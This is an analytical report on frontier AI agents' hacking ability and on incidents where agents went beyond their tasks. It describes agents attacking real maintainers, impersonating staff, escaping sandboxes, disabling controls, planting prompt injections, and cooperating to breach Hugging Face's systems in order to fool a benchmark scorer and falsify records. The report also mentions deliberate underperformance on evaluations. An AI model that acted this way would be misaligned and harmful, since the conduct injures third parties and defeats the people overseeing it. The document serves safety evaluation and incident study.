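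Even 50 million tokens may be too few to show a model's full ability. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they compared on the capture-the-flag challenges were still improving when they reached that limit. Newer models solved more of the challenges, did so more reliably, and generally needed fewer tokens for those they solved. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

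How much a large budget matters depends on the kind of harm. An office agent that comes across a locked archive during another job probably won't use 50 million tokens to get in, but a criminal group that wants the contents can easily afford to. AISI and Irregular suggest measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that work. If a run costs $10 and one run in 20 works, each success costs $200, which is cheap for an attack that would otherwise take a skilled person several days.

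### Results on the cyber ranges

On the ranges, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run. The main results from the first half of 2026 were these:

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of 16 of 32 steps; no complete run | No complete run |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | Complete in 3 of 10 runs; average of 22 steps | No complete run |
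| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Complete in 6 of 10 runs | Complete in 3 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | Complete in 3 of 10 runs | No complete run |

Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, which are versions saved during the model's development. AISI takes the difference between them as a sign that a model's abilities can change noticeably without a new release. The results on The Last Ones are weak evidence for this. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate of about 45%, a gap at least as wide as 3 versus 6 successes in 10 attempts would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence because no model had completed it before.

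The first checkpoint failed on Cooling Tower, but AISI notes that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer parts of that range. The result therefore doesn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

Attackers can often try again after a failure, which raises their overall chance of success. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 83%. On a real network, the attempts wouldn't be independent if the first failure alerted the owner.

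### The arithmetic of long chains

If an attack has 32 necessary steps and an agent completes each one 95% of the time, independently of the rest, it finishes 0.95^32, or about 19%, of its attacks. At 98% per step it finishes 52%, and at 99% it finishes 72%.

Small gains in reliability per step therefore have large effects on long attacks. A rise from 95% to 98% would nearly triple the number of completed attacks, but an evaluator who tested single steps would see only a modest improvement. On the same assumptions, finishing 3 runs in 10 requires about 96.3% reliability per step, and finishing 6 in 10 requires about 98.4%.

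Real chains are less regular than this, partly because some steps are much harder than others. Suppose an agent always succeeds at 31 steps and succeeds at the last one half the time. It finishes 50% of its attacks, whereas 32 equally hard steps with the same average reliability, 98.4%, would give a 60% completion rate. The first Mythos checkpoint's results hint at such unevenness. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, a model that completed 30% of its runs would average about 18 steps. The checkpoint averaged 22, which is consistent with getting through the early steps easily and then stalling at a few difficult ones, though ten runs are too few to be sure.

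Agents also retry failed steps. An agent that succeeds at each step 70% of the time, with one try per step, would finish a 32-step attack about once in 90,000 runs. With three independent tries per step, it would succeed at each step 97.3% of the time and finish 42% of its runs. Noticing a failure and trying something else can therefore matter more than getting each step right the first time. Retrying helps less when the agent keeps making the same mistake, or when an early error makes the goal impossible to reach.

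Completing one step can also make later ones easier. For example, an administrator's password stolen at step 8 may make the next five steps trivial. For all these reasons, raising an agent's average score on single challenges to the 32nd power would poorly predict its performance on a range, so evaluators have to run the whole attack.

### A hardened network

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had weak defences, and by spring 2026 the best models could finish both. AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted route through it, and published the results in December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security.

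The network had separate corporate, management and research areas, a dedicated computer for administrators' work, and software on its machines to detect malicious activity. The agent started without a login, and its only guidance was the objective of gaining an administrator's control over the research area.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in 12 out of 12 runs about one time in 20, so GPT-6.2 Astra's result doesn't establish that its true rate is close to 100%. Still, its success rate was much higher than any model had achieved on the earlier, easier ranges that spring.

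Multiplying the success rates of an attack's steps suggests how one model can fail every time and its successor succeed every time without a sudden leap in any single skill. If an attack has 32 equally hard steps, a model that completes each one 90% of the time will finish only about 3% of its attacks, so a handful of runs will probably include no successes. The change may also have gone beyond reliability at each step. Help Net Security quotes AISI's account of agents that formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which none had done on AISI's earlier ranges.

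Success also took less time and money. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A 15-hour run gives an alert defender plenty of time to notice the agent, but Zero Energy had only automatic detection software running, with no security team, human or AI, to respond.

A mistake in AISI's network settings let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the outside. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about what they can do inside a network than about whether they could get in. AISI plans to test agents starting from both outside and inside the network in the next version. It had also switched off one of Windows' protections for stored credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation.

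Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, called the result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. His caution seems right, because the test used a small simulated network without real users, old equipment or the cloud services most companies rely on. Still, until this result, models had beaten only networks designed to be beatable, which had offered some reassurance.

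### How far the scores carry over to real attacks

The most important difference between these tests and a real intrusion is that the tests have no active defenders. On the earlier ranges, AISI didn't penalise agents for actions that would have set off alarms, so an agent could try one password after another, or scan every machine on the network, with no consequence beyond the tokens it used.

In the example with three tries per step, the agent finished 42% of its attacks when there were no defenders. If each failed try had a one-in-five chance of alerting someone who then removed the agent, it would finish only about 5%. The true effect may be smaller, because an agent facing such defenders would probably become more careful. But a range with no penalty for failed tries can't show whether agents can avoid detection, and its scores could be far too high for a well-watched network. The scores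 may be closer to the truth for the many small organisations that have nobody watching.

Evaluators run most of these tests with cyber safeguards switched off, so the scores measure what a model can do without them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) separately assesses the model's cyber ability against a danger threshold and how well its safeguards resist attack. AISI has found that models anyone can download reach similar abilities some months later, so safeguards also offer less protection over time.

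AISI's capture-the-flag suite covers only some of the skills a real attack needs. AISI bases its estimates for long tasks on six examples, and has timed experts on few of them. It has so few ranges that it doesn't use them to calculate time horizons. A model might do unusually well or badly on these particular tasks, and nobody could tell from the scores alone.

Other weaknesses in the tests make the scores too low. AISI mostly uses a simple harness. According to Help Net Security, AISI thinks a better harness, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could each have improved the results on Zero Energy. A skilled criminal would use all three, and tests of unaided agents don't measure how much a model adds to such a person's abilities.

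A score can also be misleading if the agent cheated. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that finds the flag by a shortcut may lack the skill the task was meant to test, although finding the shortcut can also take skill. Evaluators therefore need to read the records of successful runs as well as count the successes.

Tests would understate a model's ability if it deliberately underperformed. AISI found in 2025 that models could sometimes do this when prompted, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. The possibility has become harder to dismiss because newer models seem better at recognising tests. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi lists much higher awareness of evaluations among the main findings of Google's report on that model, and considers it unclear how much this affects the results.

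Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes an argument that some sceptics make from real-world outcomes. Anthropic had treated Mythos Preview as dangerous enough to start a programme of more than $100 million to secure critical software, yet GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks and was released without causing a catastrophe. This is a reasonable argument against the idea that a high score leads straight to disaster, but much weaker evidence that the ability isn't real. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards, attackers need time to put a new tool to use, and a few months without a catastrophe would be likely even if the yearly risk had risen a good deal. System owners can also use the same models to find and fix their own vulnerabilities, and according to AISI, defenders had already reported significant advances in doing so by May 2026.

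## Controlled tests of whether agents stay within their task

To measure how often agents go beyond their task unasked, evaluators give an agent a task with limits and count the runs in which it crosses them. The resulting rate of unsanctioned action serves as the probability of an attempt in calculations of expected harm.

Rates of how often agents go outside their task are scarcer than scores for hacking ability and harder to interpret. A program can score a hacking test by checking the flag, but in a test of conduct someone has to read what the agent did and judge whether it fell outside the task. The result can depend on how the evaluators worded the instructions, which barriers they put up, and whether the agent believed its surroundings were real. The most informative results so far date from the second half of 2026, and many of them originated in an ordinary hacking test that went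 wrong.

### AISI's runs with live internet access

In July 2026 AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. In 122 runs with seven models, it asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. The law firm Pinsent Masons, citing the institute's technical report, notes that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

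In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, went beyond its task in 21% of its runs, compared with 3% for Sol. If the two models had the same true rate and the runs were independent, there would be a less than 2% chance of Mythos 5 accounting for nine or more of the ten runs that went beyond the task.

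But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages inviting other agents working on the same challenge to cooperate, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these. According to AISI, most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, so the model would probably start something like this less than 21% of the time with no example to follow. The other five models had no incidents, but that doesn't mean much either, because they had only about nine runs each. A model with a true rate of 20% would get through nine runs without an incident about 13% of the time.

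In the most serious sequence, an attempted supply-chain attack, an agent researched a software project's maintainers and then used invented identities to press one of them to approve its malicious code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. And it tried to plant hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. This is prompt injection, an attack that agents can also fall victim to.

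None of this worked, and AISI found no resulting harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public, suspicious of it, opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI says that several attempts came close to succeeding and that stopping them depended on an alert person. The institute's own defences were slow to catch the activity, which began on 25 July. The security team noticed it on 28 July because data was leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and then stopped every run within an hour.

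### Replays of the attack

To test whether the attack on the software project was a fluke, Anthropic repeatedly gave a model the transcript of the run up to a particular point and let it continue. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports the results, which Anthropic published on 23 October. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of its replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13% of theirs under similar conditions.

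The 83% is the chance that Mythos 5 attacks somebody once it has reached that point. Most runs never get there, so the chance that it attacks during any given task is lower. If one run in 50 led to a comparable situation, and the model attacked in 83% of those, it would attack in about 1.7% of all runs.

The comparison with the other models also needs some care, because the transcript contained plans and reasoning that Mythos 5 had produced, and another model might never have reached the same point. Still, the gap between 83% and at most 13% is so wide that it most likely reflects a real difference between the models.

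AISI published its own review on the same day, and both organisations examined whether a warning would stop the model. AISI repeatedly told Mythos 5 that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. When AISI asked whether continuing would cause harm, the model often acknowledged the risk and then continued, according to Kumari. Anthropic told the model that it was on the wrong path to its goal and was dealing with real developers. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) quotes the company's finding that the model was "very difficult to shift".

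The agent's loop may partly explain this. By the time a warning arrives, the prompt already holds the agent's plan and its reasons for the plan, and the warning is a short passage near the end. The model may be continuing a pattern it has already set. Whatever the cause, a supervisor who notices such an attack can't count on stopping it with a message, and needs a way to cut off the agent's access.

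### The same behaviour in simulation

Evaluators can test whether agents stay within their task without endangering anyone if they simulate every target, including those outside the task. In simulations whose results AISI published on 28 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Kumari, AISI has noted that several models carried out such attacks in simulated tests, so the behaviour isn't limited to Mythos 5.

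It's less clear why Astra's rate is higher. To complete an attack, an agent has to start one and have the skill to finish it, and Astra is more skilled than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on short tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, Astra succeeded every time and Sol succeeded 85% of the time. If both models started a ten-step attack equally often and succeeded at each step at these rates, Astra would finish every attack and Sol would finish about 20% of them (0.85^10). Astra would then complete five times as many attacks as Sol while attempting no more. This is only an illustration, because a real supply-chain attack also takes other skills, such as deceiving a maintainer. But it shows why the rate of completed attacks is a poor measure of a model's propensity to attack, even though it's the rate that matters to the victims.

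OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both this and AISI's result can be true, because an overall rate counts trivial and serious violations alike. Suppose that in 1,000 runs each, Sol breaks a minor rule 200 times and completes 10 serious attacks, while Astra does so 100 and 45 times. Astra would have fewer total violations (145 versus 210) but more than four times as many serious attacks.

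There was other evidence of the problem when Astra was released. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes outside tests in which the model exceeded its scope. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

On 28 September, OpenAI said that it was delaying the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to Associated Press. The company said that the model had become much better at completing tasks, but that it had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The delay doesn't provide a rate of such behaviour to compare with other models. It is still some evidence that the concerns were serious, because a company competing for customers has little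 reason to delay a release over a trivial finding.

### An impossible task and a real website

AISI's July agents had instructions to hack something, but Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, gave its agents a task that had nothing to do with hacking. In October 2026 it asked them to fetch the official answers to ten problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. The ten problems didn't exist, and the instructions repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up.

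The agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with the safeguards built into Google's developer service switched on. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that there were 80 agents and that they were allowed to look for the answers on Epoch's public website.

TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* gives the most complete timeline. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's site for administrators' credentials and for records of past FrontierMath evaluations. Epoch noticed and opened a channel for the agents to message its staff. Over three hours, the agents sent 487 messages, some under the names of real Epoch employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy address Epoch had set up. If all 40 agents were equally active, each made a request about every 12 seconds. They also tried more than 200 times to open the evaluation records and at least once to inject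 commands into the site's database.

Trajectory Labs discovered this by reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. The two organisations agreed to continue on a copy of the site, and Trajectory Labs added barriers as the agents got past the earlier ones:

| Barrier | What agents did |
|---|---|
| A copy of the site, with traffic redirected to it | Worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's network address and connected directly |
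| A block on the addresses they had used | Switched to another address |
| A filter against direct connections to Epoch | Read the site's public pages through an outside service |
| Full isolation, with a fake control that appeared to block the network | Disabled the control in all three complete runs |

Some agents also used a shared store of software packages as a message board to exchange ways around the restrictions. One agent posted a technique that worked on a deliberately vulnerable copy of the site, and another used it to obtain credentials and complete the task.

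From 26 October, Epoch knowingly took part in further experiments with internet access. The agents made more than 65,000 requests to the decoy and again impersonated people. Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026).

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff, but accessed no private data. This conduct is well established, since Trajectory Labs observed it from the agents' side and Epoch from the target's. The claim that Argon was responsible depends on Trajectory Labs alone, because Epoch hasn't independently verified which model the agents ran on. If Trajectory Labs is right, ordinary safety measures gave little warning. thezvi, reviewing Google's safety report, judged Argon relatively well aligned on everyday measures such as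 resistance to prompt injection.

The experiment is better evidence of what agents will do under pressure than of how often they do it. The 40 agents shared a message board, so they weren't independent trials. The isolated runs are better for estimating a rate, but there were only three, and a model that disabled the control just 37% of the time would still do so in all three about one time in 20. Measuring the effect of the order never to give up would require running the same task without it.

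Trajectory Labs told the agents not to break in or impersonate anyone. According to Tom's Hardware, Trajectory Labs admits its own mistakes, including starting without Epoch's permission and with too few protections. It now recommends fully isolated environments even for tests unrelated to security, which seems right given that these agents were supposed to be looking up answers to mathematics problems.

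### Whether more capable agents stray more often

Astra is more capable than OpenAI's earlier models and carried out unsanctioned attacks more often in AISI's simulations. GPT-6.1 Astra was even better at completing tasks, and OpenAI withheld it because of its conduct. These cases may suggest that unsanctioned actions rise with capability, but they don't establish it.

The replays don't fit that conclusion well. All four models started from a situation where they could carry out the attack next, and one did so at least six times as often as any of the others. A difference in skill could explain why some models fail to finish such an attack, but it doesn't explain as well why they don't start one. Anthropic also says its newer models are less likely than Mythos 5 to take destructive actions of this kind, according to the Associated Press. The company is describing its own products, so the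 claim needs outside confirmation.

Training is a likely cause of the difference. A model rewarded only for finishing tasks will tend to persist, while one also penalised for causing harm along the way should be more careful. Kumari reports that after a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, Anthropic said it would use further training to reduce the model's willingness to continue despite evidence of real consequences. Anthropic evidently thinks it can change this tendency without making the model less capable.

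I think training and skill both affect whether an agent attempts to go beyond its task and whether it succeeds. A more capable agent notices more routes to its goal, and a model that can't plan a supply-chain attack will never attempt one. The comparisons so far can't separate the effects of training and ability, because any two models differ in both.

A cleaner experiment would give one model different token budgets on the same task, so that training stayed constant, and count attempted attacks separately from completed ones. If attempts per run rose with the budget, the longer search for solutions would itself be leading the agent outside its task. If only completions rose, greater skill, which is the older concern, would be enough to explain the harm.

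Developers must act before that experiment is done, and its result may not matter much for their purposes. Even if training fully determines how often agents stray from their task, it has to reduce attempts at least as fast as growing skill raises the success rate to keep harm from growing. AISI's simulations suggest that OpenAI hadn't achieved this for supply-chain attacks with Astra, though one model is weak evidence of a trend.

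### How much the test conditions explain

Some agents hacked without being asked to. Trajectory Labs' agents were looking for mathematics answers, and one of Irregular's office agents forged an administrator's pass to fetch a document. Instructions may partly explain the hacking in AISI's July runs, where the agents had permission to attack a simulated network and nobody had told them the rest of the internet was off limits. But a security tester hired to attack one network doesn't normally need to be told not to invent people and deceive a stranger.

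AISI, a government body with no model to sell, disclosed its own lapse in its report. That is hard to reconcile with some commentators' suspicion, mentioned by Pinsent Masons, of a publicity stunt to show off powerful models.

The Trajectory Labs experiment used extreme instructions, and its results probably lie near the upper end of what Argon would do. But impossible tasks are less unusual than they may seem. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without leaving the intended scope. Before the July attack on Hugging Face, 30% to 40% of the tasks that OpenAI had set its agents were defective, according to Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026). Office workers also set impossible tasks when they ask for a file that somebody has deleted. Impossible tasks can't fully explain unsanctioned actions, though, because AISI also saw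 such actions in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

Anthropic says that the filters on its general-release models would have flagged what Mythos 5 did. If so, an ordinary customer's agent would have been much less likely to get as far. But catching an attack only reduces the harm and doesn't change the model's tendency to attempt one. Safeguards were on in the Trajectory Labs experiment, and Irregular built its office agents on the same production models the public can use. AI companies and their testing partners also run models without these filters, often with generous access, so the rates from AISI's tests are the relevant ones for them.

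The hardest objection to settle is that the models may have mistaken real targets for simulated ones. Anthropic has reviewed four other incidents, all from cybersecurity evaluations that told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, when a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet. That review did not include AISI's case. The evidence from AISI's runs is mixed. The technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes targets that were "in practice" real, which leaves open what the model believed.

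AISI's October review found that Mythos 5's reasoning frequently treated real targets as simulated in order to justify continuing. This could be a sincere mistake, since a message saying that the targets are real might itself be part of a test. It could also be a convenient excuse, and readers can't reliably tell which from a transcript of the model's reasoning. Agents can learn a good deal about where they are. In April, AISI described an agent in one of its sandboxes that identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it.

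The distinction matters a lot for predicting what agents will do elsewhere, though it makes no difference to a maintainer under pressure from invented people. An office agent has little reason to think that its office is simulated, so if mistaken beliefs caused most of these attacks, ordinary users should see far fewer of them than AISI's rates suggest. The Trajectory Labs experiment is evidence against this, because some of its agents recognised that they were looking at a copy of Epoch's website and went to find the real one.

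## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's live systems and copied credentials, private data and source code. Nobody had told them to do this. The intrusion is the best-documented case of unsanctioned action so far, because three parties reconstructed it from different evidence. OpenAI based its technical report on its own logs and the agents' transcripts. Hugging Face used the traces on its machines to build a forensic timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found when they studied the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices.

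The agents were working on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which they must turn a flaw into a working exploit. But the behaviour behind the attack had first appeared two months earlier, in training tasks unrelated to hacking.

### Warnings from May to July

On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete. The task relied on files in Google Drive, which the agent couldn't open because it had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. After a long search for a solution, the agent attacked Artifactory, JFrog's service for storing software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory so that agents could install programs without going online, and it was one of the few systems the agent could reach. The attack failed but left a file behind.

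Four days later, another agent needed a protein database that it couldn't download. It reasoned that an agent working elsewhere might have the file, and stored a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found notes like this and added their own, which grew into a message board. OpenAI had given all the agents the same Artifactory credential, so they could use the board without hacking anything.

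By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. OpenAI says an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym found a previously unknown flaw that let them turn the shared credential into an administrator's. They created their own accounts and could soon run commands on the service. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

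The agents continued for another week, until the volume of their activity took Artifactory down late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage found that agents had administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline, built a fresh copy, withdrew the shared credential and blocked the vulnerable paths. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't recognize the significance of the agents' messages to one another. After fixing the flaws it knew about, OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July with the same model and the same benchmark. It now accepts that it could have acted sooner on some of these early signs.

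### The attack, stage by stage

Each stage gave the agents something they needed for the next. The times are in UTC and come from OpenAI:

| Date | What the agents did | What they gained |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Found new ways through the rebuilt Artifactory | Internet access and a new message board |
| 9 July | Broke into a test application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the public | A machine outside OpenAI to work from |
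| 10 July | Found credentials in a public dataset | Access to 14 Hugging Face users' accounts, with permission to upload |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Got a Hugging Face server to open a doctored dataset they had just uploaded | Files from the server, including working credentials |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Used a second kind of doctored upload | The ability to run commands, eventually on 41 production workers |
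| 11–12 July | Used credentials found on those workers | Administrator-level access to groups of Hugging Face's machines |
| 12–13 July | Entered Hugging Face's private network | Private data and four private code repositories |

OpenAI's repairs to Artifactory didn't keep the agents offline for long. The first runs that Wijk and colleagues could examine began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and just after midnight an agent reached a public website. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. When the second tried to connect to the internet, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went through Artifactory instead. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that JFrog credited OpenAI in a later update with finding eight vulnerabilities.

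Hugging Face's servers open the files that users upload, which allowed the doctored dataset to make a server return its own settings, including credentials. Those credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes later. Once agents could run commands on a single worker, a server process that handles uploaded datasets, they gained administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. A cluster is a group of machines that run a company's services together.

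The agents also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code store and internal messaging. They used the company's private network to bypass the protections on its code. Some of the data they copied was benchmark material, including a private 731 MB file from CyberGym, the test of known software flaws.

Hugging Face avoided some worse outcomes. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed that the company adopt the change, but nobody merged it into the product. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download. Such tampering might have spread the damage to many other companies.

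#### Counting the actions

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) gives the daily totals, including 7,677 actions on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. The 17,600 total somewhat overstates the activity inside Hugging Face, because the campaign entered the company's production systems only on 11 July (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*), and 28% of the recorded actions came on the two days before.

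The timelines differ in some details. In Hugging Face's timeline, agents ran a command with full control of an outside machine at 04:01 on 9 July, while in OpenAI's, the first confirmed command on the Modal customer's machine came at 08:30. The difference is unimportant, but it suggests that both companies' records are incomplete.

It's also unclear how far the attack would have gone if the agents had kept running. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of them stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues identified as the most important coordinators. The researchers don't know why, but think an outside process probably ended the runs. Activity had therefore already fallen considerably when Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July.

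### How 1,200 agents came to work together

OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents and meant each one to work alone. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the new message board, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The main message board began late on 8 July with an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. It had noticed that agents could create folders in a shared part of Artifactory and see the names of each other's folders, so it created one whose name asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

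About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget joined. The first agent passed on its notes, and the new agent began to organise the others. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that received them often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received work that originated with this agent.

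The agents developed rules as they went along. They could announce a "hold" on a shared resource or veto another agent's plan, and some had personal mailboxes. After one agent accidentally posted in another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. The rules often worked, but in one case an agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead.

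Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to end their own run, because the results might help the rest. Other agents recruited them for this, sometimes insistently. One agent was told that its score was already lost and that the experiment would save hundreds. Olson objected to talk of "sacrifice", which referred to this behaviour. The agents used the word in their messages, but that needn't imply that they had feelings about it. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes that they carried the habit over to the improvised board.

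### What the agents were looking for

The investigators agree that the agents were trying to cheat on the benchmark, but they emphasize different goals. In the timeline that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face infers that the agent was trying to "steal the test solutions". OpenAI likewise describes agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked.

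Their explanation fits the sequence of events better. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, the strings that prove success, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But their instructions said they would fail if they used anything other than the specified vulnerability, and they concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would check this by reading the transcript of each run. So they needed a way past the check more than they needed answers, and they thought Hugging Face might hold the scorer's code or records of earlier runs.

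Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of other runs. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. For example, an agent might want records of old runs to learn how the scorer had judged them.

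OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check. An agent could have submitted the flag it had worked out on the first evening and received full marks, so the attack was unnecessary even as a way of cheating. The agents kept cheating even though they believed the check was on, and that belief gave them a reason to learn how to evade it. Some agents also falsified records of what they had done.

The break-in succeeded, but Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the agents had achieved its purpose, which was to find a general way to fool the scorer. OpenAI nonetheless writes that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives.

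### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Fortune added that the models may not have regarded their work as cheating. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues published a month later make Fortune's suggestion hard to maintain.

Agents often stated in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

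One agent saw that another was probably uploading malicious datasets, called this malicious activity and kept away. A few others set themselves limits. One kept using stolen access but wouldn't delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, because it saw a serious ethical risk. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher to ask for access to their data, because it considered this social engineering, which means tricking people into giving help or access. The agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea.

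A search of all the transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered telling a human, and none of them did so. Some thought reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no way to do it. A few posted their concerns to the message board instead.

AISI's tests did not settle whether agents attack real targets only because they mistake them for simulated ones. In these transcripts, many agents recognised Hugging Face as a real company's system outside the test and attacked it anyway. The researchers looked for this awareness in only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time, so it is uncertain how common it was. But the agents that voiced ethical doubts usually carried on, so a model's ability to recognise a boundary is weak evidence that it will respect one.

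### The two models

An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never intended to release it. Part of its training took place while the accidental message board and the route to the internet were available, so it may have learned to look for such things.

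Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, played a smaller part. One Sol agent repeated an exploit that another agent had developed and ran code on a Hugging Face worker, but the company's systems blocked its attempts to go further. Other Sol agents read small amounts of private data. Sol's cyber filters were off for the test, so these agents had fewer restrictions than a customer's would.

The 95% and 5% shares don't show which model was more likely to join, because the public reports don't give the number of agents OpenAI launched with each model. If OpenAI launched 20 times as many agents with the research model as with Sol, the two models joined at about the same rate.

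### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing who was behind it. The disclosure incorrectly suggested that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a model that anyone can download.

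The company also had trouble investigating the attack. It first sent the logs to commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish studying an attack from carrying one out. This was an unwelcome side effect of cyber safeguards, which hindered the victim of an attack by agents that ran without them. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that it ran on its own machines, and says it did in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have such a model ready before an attack.

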